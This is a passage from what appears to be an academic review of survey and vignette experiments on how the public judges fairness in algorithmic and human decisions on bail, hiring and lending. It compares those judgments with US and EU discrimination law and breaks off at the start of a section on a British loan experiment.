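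Surveys seem more useful for finding complaints that equality law does not cover. In the Netherlands, these include premiums that seem arbitrary, premiums that customers cannot influence and policies that exclude most occupations. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues find little protection against these practices elsewhere in EU law. Most of the AI Act's insurance rules apply only to health and life policies. Data protection law may limit what insurers collect, but it does not prohibit such pricing. A driver who pays more because her house number is 10A will usually have no discrimination claim, although at least 72% of respondents disagreed that such a premium is fair.

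## Experiments that offer a choice between blind and attribute-using algorithms

The surveys did not mention that leaving race or gender out of an algorithm can also do harm. Other researchers have told people how a blind algorithm and an alternative would each affect the groups concerned, and asked them to choose between the two.

### How a blind tool can overstate women's risk

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to detain 400 defendants with the same criminal record, 300 men and 100 women. If she released them all, 60% of the men and 40% of the women would commit another offence. A blind tool does not use sex, so it gives everyone the average risk of 55%. If the judge detains anyone whose risk is at least 50%, she will detain all 400. With a tool that uses sex, she would detain the men and release the women.

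| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 300 | 100 |
| Would reoffend if released | 180 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Score from the blind tool | 55% | 55% |
| Detained with the blind tool | 300 | 100 |
| Score from the tool that uses sex | 60% | 40% |
| Detained with the tool that uses sex | 300 | 0 |

Forty of the 100 women would reoffend if released. Corbett-Davies and Goel show in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that the right threshold is the cost of detaining one person divided by the benefit of preventing one crime. A threshold of 50% therefore means that preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone. If detaining one person costs 1 unit, detaining all 100 women costs 100 units and prevents 40 crimes, a benefit of 80 units. The judge should release them by her own standard, but she cannot tell this from the blind score.

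The COMPAS score used in Broward County, Florida, ran from 1 to 10 and did not take sex into account. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that judges who considered sex could detain fewer people without making the public less safe. Wisconsin, where the *Loomis* case arose, uses gender-specific tools for this reason.

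The Broward percentages are probably too high for both sexes because, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the widely used dataset that the news organisation ProPublica compiled contains too many reoffenders. The gap between men and women also varies by tool and place. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) examines the Arnold score, a pretrial score for violent crime that leaves out sex and race. In Kentucky, men and women with the same score had similar rates of violent reoffending, although the men's rate was consistently higher.

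Blinding can hurt racial minorities too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compares models that select college applicants by predicting their grades. If a college is willing to have 14% of its students earn a grade average below 2.75, a race-blind model admits a class that is 7% Black, while a model that uses race admits a class that is 19% Black. The blind model ranks some Black applicants too low because test scores and other school records predict college grades differently for Black and white students.

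But *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) cautions that algorithms that use race or gender may be socially or politically unacceptable even where they are legal.

### The 2020 experiment

In July 2020, Nyarko and colleagues tested how firmly Americans object to such tools. They recruited 1,009 adults who matched the US population in sex, age and ethnicity, and explained to them how judges decide whom to detain before trial. Half of the participants chose between a blind tool and one that uses race, and the other half chose between a blind tool and one that uses gender. All of them indicated whether their preference was strong or slight.

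A control group of 126 people chose without further information. Of those who considered race, 90% preferred the blind tool (76% strongly) and 10% preferred the tool that uses race. Of those who considered gender, 65% preferred the blind tool and 35% preferred the tool that uses gender. About 63 people considered each attribute, so the margin of error is about 7 points for race and 12 for gender. More than half of those who preferred the tool that uses gender said that women are less likely to commit crimes, so they already knew the main argument for it.

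Another 120 people first read a short passage summarising an argument by unnamed experts. In the race version, the experts argued that because of unequal policing, three prior arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black man than in a white man, so a blind tool overestimates the Black man's risk. In the gender version, they explained that women are less likely than men to commit a violent crime after release. In both versions, the experts said the blind tool was discriminatory and suggested including the attribute.

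Answers ranged from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other one). Judging by the published percentages, the control group's average for race was about −2.2. Among people who had read the passage, the averages for race and gender were both close to 0. The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) but only just statistically significant for gender (p = 0.048). The scale had no "no preference" option, so an average near 0 means that people were divided rather than indifferent. Many still chose the blind tool, even though the passage contained only arguments against it.

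A third group, of 613 people, saw the results of a hypothetical study instead of an argument. In the study, the blind tool released 50% of defendants of each race or gender. The tool that used race or gender released 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 70% of Black or female defendants. The higher that rate was, the lower its rate for white or male defendants, so a tool that released 70% of Black defendants released 30% of white ones. Support for using race or gender rose with the share of Black or female defendants released. But even at 70%, support for using race stayed below its level among people who had read the experts' argument.

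In August and September 2020, Nyarko and colleagues ran the control and passage conditions with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Both groups started with preferences similar to the general public's, and the passage had about the same effect on them. This surprised the researchers, because lawyers have been among the most vocal advocates of blinding on principle.

### Whether the objection is a matter of principle

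When participants explained their choice in their own words, many called the use of race immoral, and hardly anyone mentioned outcomes. The researchers then showed them two reasons for leaving race or gender out and asked which was closer to their own view. One was that it is wrong to judge a defendant by what other members of the group have done. The other was that using the attribute could put more Black or female defendants in jail. In the control group, 25% chose the reason about outcomes, compared with 32% of the other participants. The passage affected people who chose this reason most, but those who chose the reason about judging individuals also became more open to using race when it meant releasing more Black defendants.

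Nyarko and colleagues conclude that a large share of the public values blinding as a way to get fairer outcomes and does not consider it an absolute moral rule. The experiment supports the second claim, because someone who thinks it is always wrong to sort defendants by race should give the same answer whichever group benefits, and many participants evidently did not hold that view.

It is less clear that they cared about outcomes for the group. The passage described two problems with blind tools, which put Black defendants at a disadvantage and misjudge how dangerous individuals are. Many people who chose the tool that uses race after reading the passage wrote that it would make better predictions, and only two clearly gave the release of more Black defendants as their reason. The release figures, which showed only the group outcome, persuaded people less than the passage did. Nyarko and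 colleagues suggest that this is because the passage had more relatable examples. Another explanation is that people dislike inaccurate judgments about individuals. In the 2016 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, a gain in accuracy alone doubled approval of using race. People can object to misjudging individuals on principle, so changing their answer doesn't prove that they were thinking about group outcomes.

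Nyarko and colleagues also compared the control group with people who learned that the tool that uses race would release fewer Black defendants. The two groups gave almost identical answers, so the researchers infer that the control group had already assumed that using race would hurt Black defendants. That may be right, but 76% of the control group had chosen the lowest point on the scale, so learning about this effect could hardly have lowered the answers further. The two groups would also have answered alike if people reject the use of race whatever its effects.

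The assumption had some basis. In the Kentucky study, Black defendants reoffended slightly more often, according to official records, than white defendants with the same Arnold score, so a tool that learned from those records and used race would raise Black defendants' scores. The records may reflect unequal policing, and Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy way to correct for this, because arrests and convictions are usually the only outcomes a tool can learn from. The passage on race described something that can happen under certain conditions, but participants could not know how common those conditions are.

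Participants also read no reply to the experts, such as a warning that officials could abuse a tool that uses race, a danger Nyarko and colleagues raise at the end of their article. Some participants may have deferred to the experts, and in July 2020, two months after police killed George Floyd, an argument about unequal policing was probably easy to accept. The experiment shows that a few sentences can change people's answers, but not whether the new answers would last if people heard opposing arguments.

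Later work also suggests that such answers depend on guidance. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025) asked people how an employment agency should allocate places in a job-coaching programme. Participants who had first worked with an ethical framework based on costs and benefits chose different measures of fairness from those who had not. People who know nothing about the effects of blinding also rely on assumptions, so it would be a mistake to treat the answers given without guidance in either study as the true ones.

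The release figures also did not show how many released defendants would reoffend. In the example with 400 defendants, releasing the women leads to 40 further offences. A participant who knew only that more women would go free could imagine that none of them was dangerous, or that many were. The researchers left public safety out because there are many ways to measure it and a full account would have been hard to follow. They add that no participant's written comments asked for the information. But people often fail to notice what a question leaves out, and a voter deciding on a real tool would probably hear about crime from its opponents.

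### Experiments that state both sides

In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 American Mechanical Turk workers to compare two algorithms for bail decisions. Participants saw the advantages and drawbacks of both on bar charts, without any expert argument. In one version, an algorithm that used race granted bail to 53% of both white and Black defendants, while a blind algorithm granted it to 65% of one group and 41% of the other. In other versions, the alternative to the blind algorithm equalized accuracy or the rate of mistaken detention across the groups.

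In six versions, one algorithm used race and the other did not. Participants showed no statistically significant preference in any of them, and at least 24% preferred each algorithm. Nyarko and colleagues later cited this study as finding a general preference for blind algorithms, which overstates the result. Only about 40 people saw each version, so a moderate preference could have gone undetected, but one as lopsided as 90% to 10% would have been hard to miss. Opinion was divided when using race clearly produced equality of some kind, even though nobody had argued for using race.

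Participants also rated each algorithm separately. When the blind algorithm granted bail to fewer white defendants than Black ones, 80.6% considered it mostly or completely fair, compared with 51.2% when it granted bail to fewer Black defendants. This difference is large but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, it suggests that people judge blind algorithms partly by which racial group they disadvantage.

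Few participants thought of proxies. In 6.2% of the written comments on blind algorithms with unequal results, participants suggested that race or some other sensitive variable must still have played a role. The other commenters seem to have taken "does not use race" to mean that race had no influence. In eight of the study's 12 versions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either algorithm, so choosing an algorithm did not mean approving of it.

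The largest recent study is Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*. In August 2023, 1,975 American adults each made 12 choices between two algorithms for decisions about loans, insurance and healthcare. The equal treatment algorithm is blind but makes more mistakes about a group such as women or people of colour. The equal impact algorithm removes this gap but is less accurate overall. The researchers randomly varied the size of the gap and the loss of accuracy.

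Participants chose equal impact in 53.5% of cases. They chose it 65% of the time when it lowered accuracy by 5 points, but 39% of the time when it lowered accuracy by 20. Support rose from 47% to 61% as the gap in mistakes under equal treatment grew from 5% to 20%. Support was similar whether the blind algorithm disadvantaged women (53%), people of colour (56%) or people with disabilities (52%).

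Some participants may have struggled with phrases such as "20% more likely to be misclassified", so the researchers ran a second experiment with simpler numbers. They asked 594 people about a bank whose blind algorithm judged 90 of 100 applicants correctly. In the version with the largest gap, it wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal-impact alternative wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. The estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 83% when it reduced accuracy by 2 points and 15% when it reduced accuracy by 15 points. It was 29% when the blind algorithm's gap between men and women was 4 points and 73% when the gap was 20 points.

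These experiments confirm that Americans will give up a blind algorithm if its effects are bad enough. They are a harder test of this than the 2020 experiment, in which Nyarko and colleagues used a passage where adding race or gender improves predictions. In the experiments by Mourali and colleagues, the alternative to blinding makes predictions less accurate, and many people still choose it. These people can't be choosing it for accuracy, so the outcome for the group must matter to them. But support falls steeply as accuracy declines, so most people treat neither equal outcomes nor blinding as an absolute principle.

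### Job applicants who learn nothing about the effects

Blinding still appeals to people when nobody mentions its drawbacks. In *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) asked 575 full-time US workers to imagine applying for a job. All participants read that the employer screens applications with algorithms designed for fair recruitment. Some also read that the algorithms are blind to characteristics such as race and gender. Others read either that Black and white applicants would have similar chances of an interview, or that equally qualified Black and white applicants would have similar chances. The control group read nothing further.

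The blind version scored 3.57 out of 5 for the fairness of the procedure, compared with 3.35 for the control version. The version that promised similar chances for all applicants scored 3.31, and the version that promised them for qualified applicants scored 3.39, so these promises brought little or no improvement over the control. This contradicted a 2022 prediction by Morse, Teodorescu and two co-authors that blinding would be the weakest signal of a fair procedure.

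The comparison with the two promises is unreliable, however. Readers of those notices were not significantly more likely than the control group to think that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or equal opportunities, so many may not have understood the promises. The advantage of blinding over the control notice was also small, and statistically significant among women and non-binary people but not among men. Morse and colleagues did not tell participants that a blind algorithm can still disadvantage women through proxies. The women who rated the blind algorithm highly may have wanted protection from discrimination, which is a concern about outcomes, or may have objected to classification itself.

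People seem to value some procedures for more than their results. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose between hiring systems that varied in error rate and in the rights they gave applicants. A right to have a person review a rejection raised the probability of choosing a system by about 16 percentage points. Job seekers valued this right about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, though they should have valued it more at 30% if they wanted reviews only to correct mistakes. The study did not include blinding, but it makes it more plausible that some people care about a blind procedure even when it changes nobody's result.

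### Which reading of equality law the answers fit

Before people learn about effects, their answers seem to fit the anticlassification reading, which rules out sorting people by group. People are also stricter about race than about gender, as constitutional doctrine is. But a person who holds the antisubordination reading and assumes that using race will hurt Black defendants would also choose the blind tool. The 90% who rejected the use of race in 2020 could therefore include supporters of both readings.

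When people are told about the algorithms' effects, their choices divide partly along party lines. In the 2023 experiment, Mourali and colleagues estimated a 66% probability that Democrats would choose equal impact, compared with 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. Choices in both parties also depended on accuracy. Democrats preferred the blind algorithm when the alternative was 20 points less accurate, and Republicans were evenly divided when it was only 5 points less accurate.

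After reading the passage in the 2020 experiment, participants were about equally willing to use race and gender. Courts are less willing to allow the use of race, so the informed answers also depart from the law in a way that the uninformed ones do not. Better predictions were enough to justify using sex in *Loomis*, but they might not meet the stricter constitutional test for race. In 2020, Nyarko and colleagues could still cite university admissions as the main example of a race-conscious policy that met this test. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against such admissions has made their case for race-conscious tools harder to defend.

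They proposed that officials build both versions of a tool and use the protected attribute only if it benefits the protected group. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) made them unsure whether this would be legal. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, whose fire department had discarded the results of a promotion test because no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion. The court gave weight to the expectations of firefighters who had studied for months. Officials who compared two tools on old records before using either would not disappoint such expectations, but they would still be choosing a tool because of its effects on different racial groups.

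When people support equal outcomes without knowing how an algorithm achieves them, it is also hard to tell whether they support something lawful. Mourali and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose blind algorithm is right about 70% of applicants but approves too few creditworthy people from a protected group. The bank can lower the cut-off score for everyone, which reduces accuracy to 55%, or only for the protected group, which reduces it to 65%. The second method is more accurate, but American law generally forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of a protected attribute. The participants learned how much accuracy they would give up, but not which method the bank would use.

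## Scenario experiments that vary who benefits and for what reason

People can support equal outcomes without thinking about how an algorithm would produce them. Vignette experiments can remove this ambiguity by telling participants that an algorithm or an employer prefers one group among otherwise similar people. The researchers vary which group that is, or why the employer prefers it. Some of these details matter in law and others don't, so the ratings show whether the public makes the same distinctions as the law.

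### Algorithms that favour a group

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans. The first, with 598 people, concerned hiring. Everyone read that an algorithm had learned from companies' past hiring decisions, scored applicants on their résumés and cover letters, and recommended whom to interview. A control group read nothing more. The others also learned how the algorithm treats applicants with similar qualifications:

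- The fair algorithm is equally likely to recommend them, whatever group they belong to.
- The affirmative algorithm is more likely to recommend members of groups that employers have historically discriminated against.
- The discriminatory algorithm is more likely to recommend members of groups that employers have historically favoured.

The researchers gave the algorithms these names, but the vignettes avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory" and did not name the groups. The second experiment, with 595 people, applied nearly the same text to an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release on bail.

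Participants rated how fair it was that the algorithm made recommendations, from 0 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). In the hiring experiment, the fair algorithm scored 0.7 points above the control version, the affirmative one 0.5 points below it and the discriminatory one 1.4 points below it. Participants objected to both kinds of favouritism, but less when it helped the disadvantaged. In the bail experiment, they rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about the same.

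Lima and colleagues suggest that priority makes more sense to people in hiring, where applicants compete for one job, than in bail, where one defendant's release does not depend on another's. They add that a wrongly released defendant may harm someone else.

They think the affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the US, because the Supreme Court has ruled against affirmative action in university admissions, but that EU law might allow something similar because it takes historical disadvantage into account. US law on hiring is less clear than this suggests, because employers may still follow a voluntary affirmative action plan. But the vignette mentions no plan, only that the algorithm turned out to favour some applicants. In the EU, the employer would have a stronger case because the algorithm favours the disadvantaged only among similarly qualified applicants and leaves the final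 choice to a person.

The answer also depends on the group, which participants had to imagine for themselves. Poverty is not a protected attribute under American federal law or the EU's equality directives, so favouring poor applicants would raise few legal problems. If participants were thinking of race, their average ratings for hiring are closer to the European approach, which distinguishes the two kinds of favouritism. Their ratings for bail are closer to American constitutional law, which applies the same strict test to both.

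Political views made no detectable difference to ratings of the fair algorithm. In hiring, more liberal participants judged the discriminatory algorithm more harshly. They also trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, but politics was not significantly related to how fair participants rated it. The researchers nonetheless conclude that liberals viewed the affirmative algorithm as positively as the fair one, while conservatives found it as unfair as the discriminatory one. Liberals and conservatives seem to have disagreed more clearly about whether to use the affirmative algorithm than about whether it was fair.

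In the bail experiment, participants' race mattered instead. Those who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm as fairer than white participants did, and supported it more. Race had no such effect in the hiring experiment, and gender had no such effect in either. These results are weak evidence that politics matters only in hiring and race only in bail, because the effects were small, the political trend in the bail experiment was in the same direction as in hiring, and the researchers analysed the two experiments separately.

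### Disagreement about who is disadvantaged

After rating the algorithm, participants wrote down which groups they considered historically marginalised in their country. About 82% named racial minorities, 23% named a gender (women or men), 16% named people on low incomes and 13% named LGBTQ+ people. Participants named race more often in the bail experiment and gender more often in the hiring experiment. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people. White participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities, but only in the bail experiment, the one in which race affected the ratings.

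Lima and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement about affirmative algorithms. Someone who believes that no group is disadvantaged will see an affirmative algorithm as ordinary favouritism. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, and people who disliked the algorithm may have become less willing to list the groups it would help as disadvantaged. Participants had also read in the vignette that the favoured groups had suffered discrimination. And since four in five people named racial minorities as disadvantaged, many of those who disliked the affirmative algorithm must have agreed that some group is.

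The researchers also tried to influence these beliefs. Before the vignette, some participants read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had long favoured privileged groups and how the effects persist. Others only answered questions about how fair hiring or bail decisions are, and the rest did neither. Neither the paragraphs nor the questions changed the ratings of any algorithm.

By contrast, a short passage about unequal policing changed opinion substantially in the 2020 experiment by Nyarko and colleagues. That passage explained why a blind tool would misjudge a particular Black defendant, whereas the two paragraphs described past injustice without claiming that the affirmative algorithm would judge anyone more accurately. People may be more willing to correct an error about an individual than to compensate a group for past injustice.

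### When information about injustice divides people

Reading about the general history of discrimination can affect people's judgments in ways that the average doesn't show. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), 716 Americans, about half of them white, read about a company that screens job applicants with an algorithm. In the scenario, an investigation finds that the algorithm gives Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. Half of the participants had first read two paragraphs about past and present racial discrimination in hiring.

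Participants rated several statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Two were about whether the scores are fair, and two were about whether the way the algorithm calculates them is fair. The table gives the average ratings implied by the published regression results.

| Participants | Rating | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Fairness of the scores | −1.32 | −1.59 |
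| White | Fairness of the process | −1.11 | −1.47 |
| Other racial groups | Fairness of the scores | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Other racial groups | Fairness of the process | −1.46 | −1.08 |

Every group found the algorithm unfair, but the history made white participants more critical of it and other participants less critical. These shifts nearly cancelled out across the whole sample. Participants who were not white also became less inclined to say the company should stop using the algorithm.

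This is surprising, since the algorithm discriminated against Black applicants. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people how unfair human hiring decisions have been can make an algorithm look more objective by comparison. Only 127 of the 344 participants in the second group were Black, though the researchers report similar findings when they divide the group more finely. The evidence for the shift among white participants is weaker. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain the change in their ratings of the scores, but probably not the change in their ratings of the process. The white participants who read the history were also more liberal than those who did not, which the researchers attribute to imperfect random assignment.

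Telling some participants that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, or that it could repeat human biases, made no difference overall. Other explanations can make an algorithm look better than it should. *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory* reports that online workers considered a hiring algorithm fairer when they learned how it reached its decisions as well as what it decided, even when gender was one of the main features it used. In court, an explanation showing that gender was a main feature would be evidence against the employer.

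### The employer's reason

The algorithms in these vignettes have no motive, and participants never learn whether the favoured applicants would do the job better. An experiment about human employers shows how much such reasons matter. In autumn 2020, Kuhn and Osaki (2023), in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, asked 642 American Mechanical Turk workers about a business owner called Michael (or Andrew), who is hiring his first customer representative. Michael is white. He has to choose between a Black and a white applicant, and he hires the white one because of their race. The researchers varied his reason:

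| | Weaker reason | Stronger reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | He does not enjoy interacting with Black people | His customers say they do not like interacting with Black people, and he fears losing sales |
| Statistics | A neighbour has told him about problems that others had with Black employees, such as lateness | A large network of experienced local business owners has given him reliable statistics |

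In a second set of scenarios, a Black owner turns down a white applicant for the same reasons. Each respondent judged four scenarios on a scale from "very unfair" to "very fair", which the researchers converted to a scale from −3 to 3.

Kuhn and Osaki quote a review by Marianne Bertrand and Esther Duflo, who thought many of their fellow economists would allow statistical discrimination even where it is illegal. Kuhn and Osaki's respondents, on average, rated statistical discrimination the same as discrimination out of dislike (p = 0.97). Their ratings depended instead on how strong the reason was for its kind. Weaker reasons scored 0.9 points lower than stronger ones, for both dislike and statistics.

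Respondents therefore excused statistical discrimination when the statistics were good. On average, they rated an owner who relied on the business network slightly on the fair side of the midpoint. Title VII forbids such discrimination even when the statistics are accurate, as the *Manhart* ruling shows. An owner who listened to his neighbour broke the same law, but respondents judged him much more harshly.

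Respondents were almost as lenient towards an owner who gave in to his customers' prejudice, and his average rating was indistinguishable from neutral. Many who called a decision fair explained that a business has to keep its customers to survive. Others wrote that owners may hire whomever they like, and some of them said this even of an owner who acted on his own dislike. These comments suggest that good statistics improved the ratings because they gave the owner a business reason, rather than because respondents held a special view about reasoning from group averages.

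The sample may partly explain the leniency. The researchers discarded 137 of 779 responses, mostly because they seemed automated or came from abroad. Any remaining random answers would pull the average rating towards the neutral midpoint and make respondents look more tolerant than they are. Random answers cannot explain why stronger reasons scored higher, because they would shrink that difference. The results were very similar when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

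The finding fits the surveys by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which relevance and accuracy made people more willing to let an algorithm use a piece of information. Kuhn and Osaki found that people also cared about the quality of information when a person made the decision and race was the only reason for the decision.

### Whether it matters who the victim is

Respondents rated the same decision about half a point less fair when the rejected applicant was Black than when he was white. This difference came from moderates and liberals, while conservatives rated both versions the same, slightly on the fair side. But a weak reason for the owner's decision lowered ratings by about the same amount among people of all political views, whether the applicant was Black or white.

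Respondents also compared Black people's economic opportunities with white people's. Conservatives and liberals who gave the same answer still judged discrimination differently. Among those who said that Black Americans have much less opportunity, moderates and liberals strongly condemned discrimination against Black applicants, while conservatives on average found it mildly fair. Political disagreement about discrimination therefore doesn't come only from disagreement about who is disadvantaged. Beliefs about disadvantage probably don't fully explain the split over affirmative algorithms either, although Kuhn and Osaki's respondents judged ordinary discrimination and not a preference for the disadvantaged.

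Gender has a similar effect to race. Feess, Feld and Noy surveyed 478 people in June 2020 for *People Judge Discrimination Against Women More Harshly Than Discrimination Against Men* (2021). The sample matched the US adult population fairly closely in sex, age, education, race and politics. Respondents read about a manager who hires a man despite knowing that a woman is slightly better qualified and would bring in slightly more profit. They also read the same story with the sexes reversed. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −50 (very morally right) to 50 (very morally wrong).

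The manager who rejected the woman scored 13.3 among people who read about her first, while the manager who rejected the man scored 1.5, close to neutral, among people who read about him first. Comparing each person's two answers reduces this gap from 11.8 points to 5.5. In a larger sample of 1,169 Mechanical Turk workers, the two gaps were smaller, at 6.2 and 4.1 points.

Feess and colleagues think the gap shrinks because people want to be consistent. Those who started with the female victim judged both managers an average of 6.4 points more harshly than those who started with the male victim. They apparently felt obliged to condemn the second manager after condemning the first. When the researchers pointed out to some respondents what their answers implied and let them reconsider, 43% said both cases were equally bad or good. Another 34% considered it worse to reject the woman, and 22%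 the man.

Kuhn and Osaki found a similar effect among moderates and liberals who had to judge discrimination against a second race. They estimate that once these respondents noticed the conflict between treating the races alike and protecting the poorer group, they gave the two aims about equal weight. Many people's first reaction thus depends on who the victim is, but on reflection they move towards a rule that, like employment law, protects everyone equally.

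One possible reason for the gap is that people assume a woman has had to work harder than a man to get as far, or would suffer more from being turned down. Feess and colleagues tested this by telling some respondents that both applicants had worked equally hard, that both would suffer equally, or that the industry was free of gender discrimination. This information made no difference in the representative sample. In the Mechanical Turk sample, it reduced the gap among those who had favoured women but did not remove it.

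Even the female victim's case drew only mild disapproval, at 13.3 on a scale that goes up to 50. One reason may be that respondents were not told that the manager chose the man because of his sex. An employer who picks the weaker candidate for some other reason does not break discrimination law, and some respondents may have assumed that the manager had such a reason.

An early series of studies found that the recipient's identity can also affect judgments. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports studies from 2018 and 2019 in which American Mechanical Turk workers judged how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. In the first study, 200 people knew only the rates, which ranged from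 nearly equal (55% and 50%) to very different (100% and 20%). They generally preferred the proportional split.

Another 1,800 people learned the applicants' race, and 1,800 more learned their gender. When the repayment rates were very different, these participants considered it fairer to give all the money to the better repayer than to split it equally, but only if the better repayer was Black or a woman. If he was a white man, they did not rate the two options differently. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action, but the support is limited because participants rewarded the Black or female applicant for a better record, and nobody proposed lending more to a worse repayer because of race or gender. The researchers also mostly compared which differences were statistically significant in each version, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether race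 or gender changed the ratings.

Each of the three ways to divide the money is neutral in itself, but a lender who used the winner-takes-all rule for Black applicants and the equal split for white applicants would be choosing the rule by race, which is direct discrimination.

### Unfair, but permissible?

In *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, Utz (2024) measured separately whether people found an algorithm unfair and whether they wanted it forbidden. In her first experiment, 594 people imagined applying to a bank for a large loan, with an algorithm deciding based on their finances, age, gender, marital status and race. They then saw how often the algorithm had mistakenly granted loans to people who could not repay them. In the unbiased version, the figure was about 8% for both women and men. In a second version, it was 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women,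 so the algorithm was too generous to men. In a third, the same gap favoured married people over single people.

Participants rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that the algorithm disadvantages certain groups. The averages were 4.7 for the unbiased algorithm, 5.1 for the one that favoured men and 5.2 for the one that favoured married people. The last two averages did not differ significantly. Ratings of whether it was permissible for the algorithm to make these decisions hardly differed between the algorithms, even though participants who perceived more discrimination tended to rate the algorithm as less permissible.

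Many participants had misunderstood the figures. Only 47% of those who saw the algorithm that favoured men could say afterwards that it did, and 29% thought it favoured women. Utz therefore ran a second experiment with 399 people and a larger gap between men and women (12.8% to 4.2%). The biased algorithm now scored 0.8 points higher for discrimination, but the difference in permissibility was still only 0.2 points and not statistically significant. Among participants who had understood the figures, the difference in permissibility was 0.4 points and significant. Confusion therefore explains at least part of the gap between finding an algorithm unfair and wanting to rule it out. The rest may reflect general unease about leaving loan decisions to algorithms, since even the unbiased one scored below the midpoint for permissibility.

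The other hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues points to a similar difference. Participants who considered the algorithm unfair were more likely to say that the company should change it. Whether they wanted the company to stop using it depended more on whether they trusted it. The researchers warn that fairness and trust are too closely correlated to separate their effects with confidence.

Utz chose marital status as an example of an attribute that the law does not protect. This is wrong for American lenders, whom the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids to discriminate by marital status as well as sex. British lenders may prefer married applicants, since the Equality Act's rules on services do not cover marriage. Participants who rated the two biased algorithms alike would thus agree with American law but not British law, though they may have known neither. Women even considered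 the algorithm favouring married people more discriminatory than the one favouring men. Utz suggests that they were more sensitive to an unfamiliar kind of discrimination.

She had expected women to judge the algorithm that favoured men more harshly than men did, but the two groups gave it similar ratings. By contrast, in an experiment with 602 people, Kim, Oh and Lee (2024, *Algorithmic gender bias*) found that participants considered an automated decision less fair, and trusted it less, when it discriminated against their own gender than when it discriminated against another. The effect was stronger among women and other disadvantaged gender groups than among men. Participants also reacted more strongly to bias in economic matters and at work than in other situations.

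Self-interest may have had so little influence in Utz's experiments because participants had to work out from error rates who was disadvantaged. But self-interest did not consistently shape judgments in other studies either. In the experiment with 716 people, when the paragraphs on history were left out, white participants rated the scores of an algorithm that disadvantaged Black applicants about as unfair as other participants did. Kuhn and Osaki's respondents, most of whom were white, judged discrimination against Black applicants more harshly than discrimination against white applicants.

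### What the law weighs

The next table sets the main influences on these judgments beside their role in the law.

| What changed people's judgments | Its role in discrimination law |
|---|---|
| The favoured group has historically suffered discrimination | Can matter, under the rules on positive action |
| The employer's statistics are reliable | No defence to direct discrimination, but can help to justify a neutral rule |
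| The employer acts on customers' dislike and not his own | No defence to direct discrimination by race |
| The victim is Black and not white, or a woman and not a man | None: both have the same protection |
| Someone explains how the algorithm decides | Does not make an unlawful decision lawful |

Courts have firmly rejected customers' preferences as an excuse for discrimination. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU Court of Justice found direct discrimination when a Belgian door-fitting firm announced that it would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), an American appeals court ruled that a nursing home could not keep a Black nursing assistant away from a resident who wanted only white carers. Respondents in the hiring experiment, however, regarded such preferences as a partial excuse.

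Participants also departed from the law by treating discrimination against white applicants as less serious. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim under Title VII. A group's history matters mainly when an employer defends an affirmative action plan.

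Respondents who excused the owner when the statistics were reliable applied a test that courts use only for neutral rules, such as a hiring test that white applicants pass more often than Black applicants.

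## Experiments with real money and paid work

People lose no money by calling an algorithm unfair in a questionnaire, so some researchers run experiments in which participants can act on their judgments. Participants who object to an algorithm can take money from the person who chose it, refuse to be assessed by it, or give up their own earnings.

One common design is the spectator game, which Telle and Tjøtta (2023) describe in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*. Two players start with unequal amounts of money, and a third person, the spectator, decides how much to move from one to the other. The spectator's own pay is the same whatever she decides, so greed can't explain her decision. But she may move money because one player behaved badly or just because she prefers equal pay. To separate these motives, researchers keep the amounts the same and vary what spectators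 read about the players.

### The British experiment on bank loans

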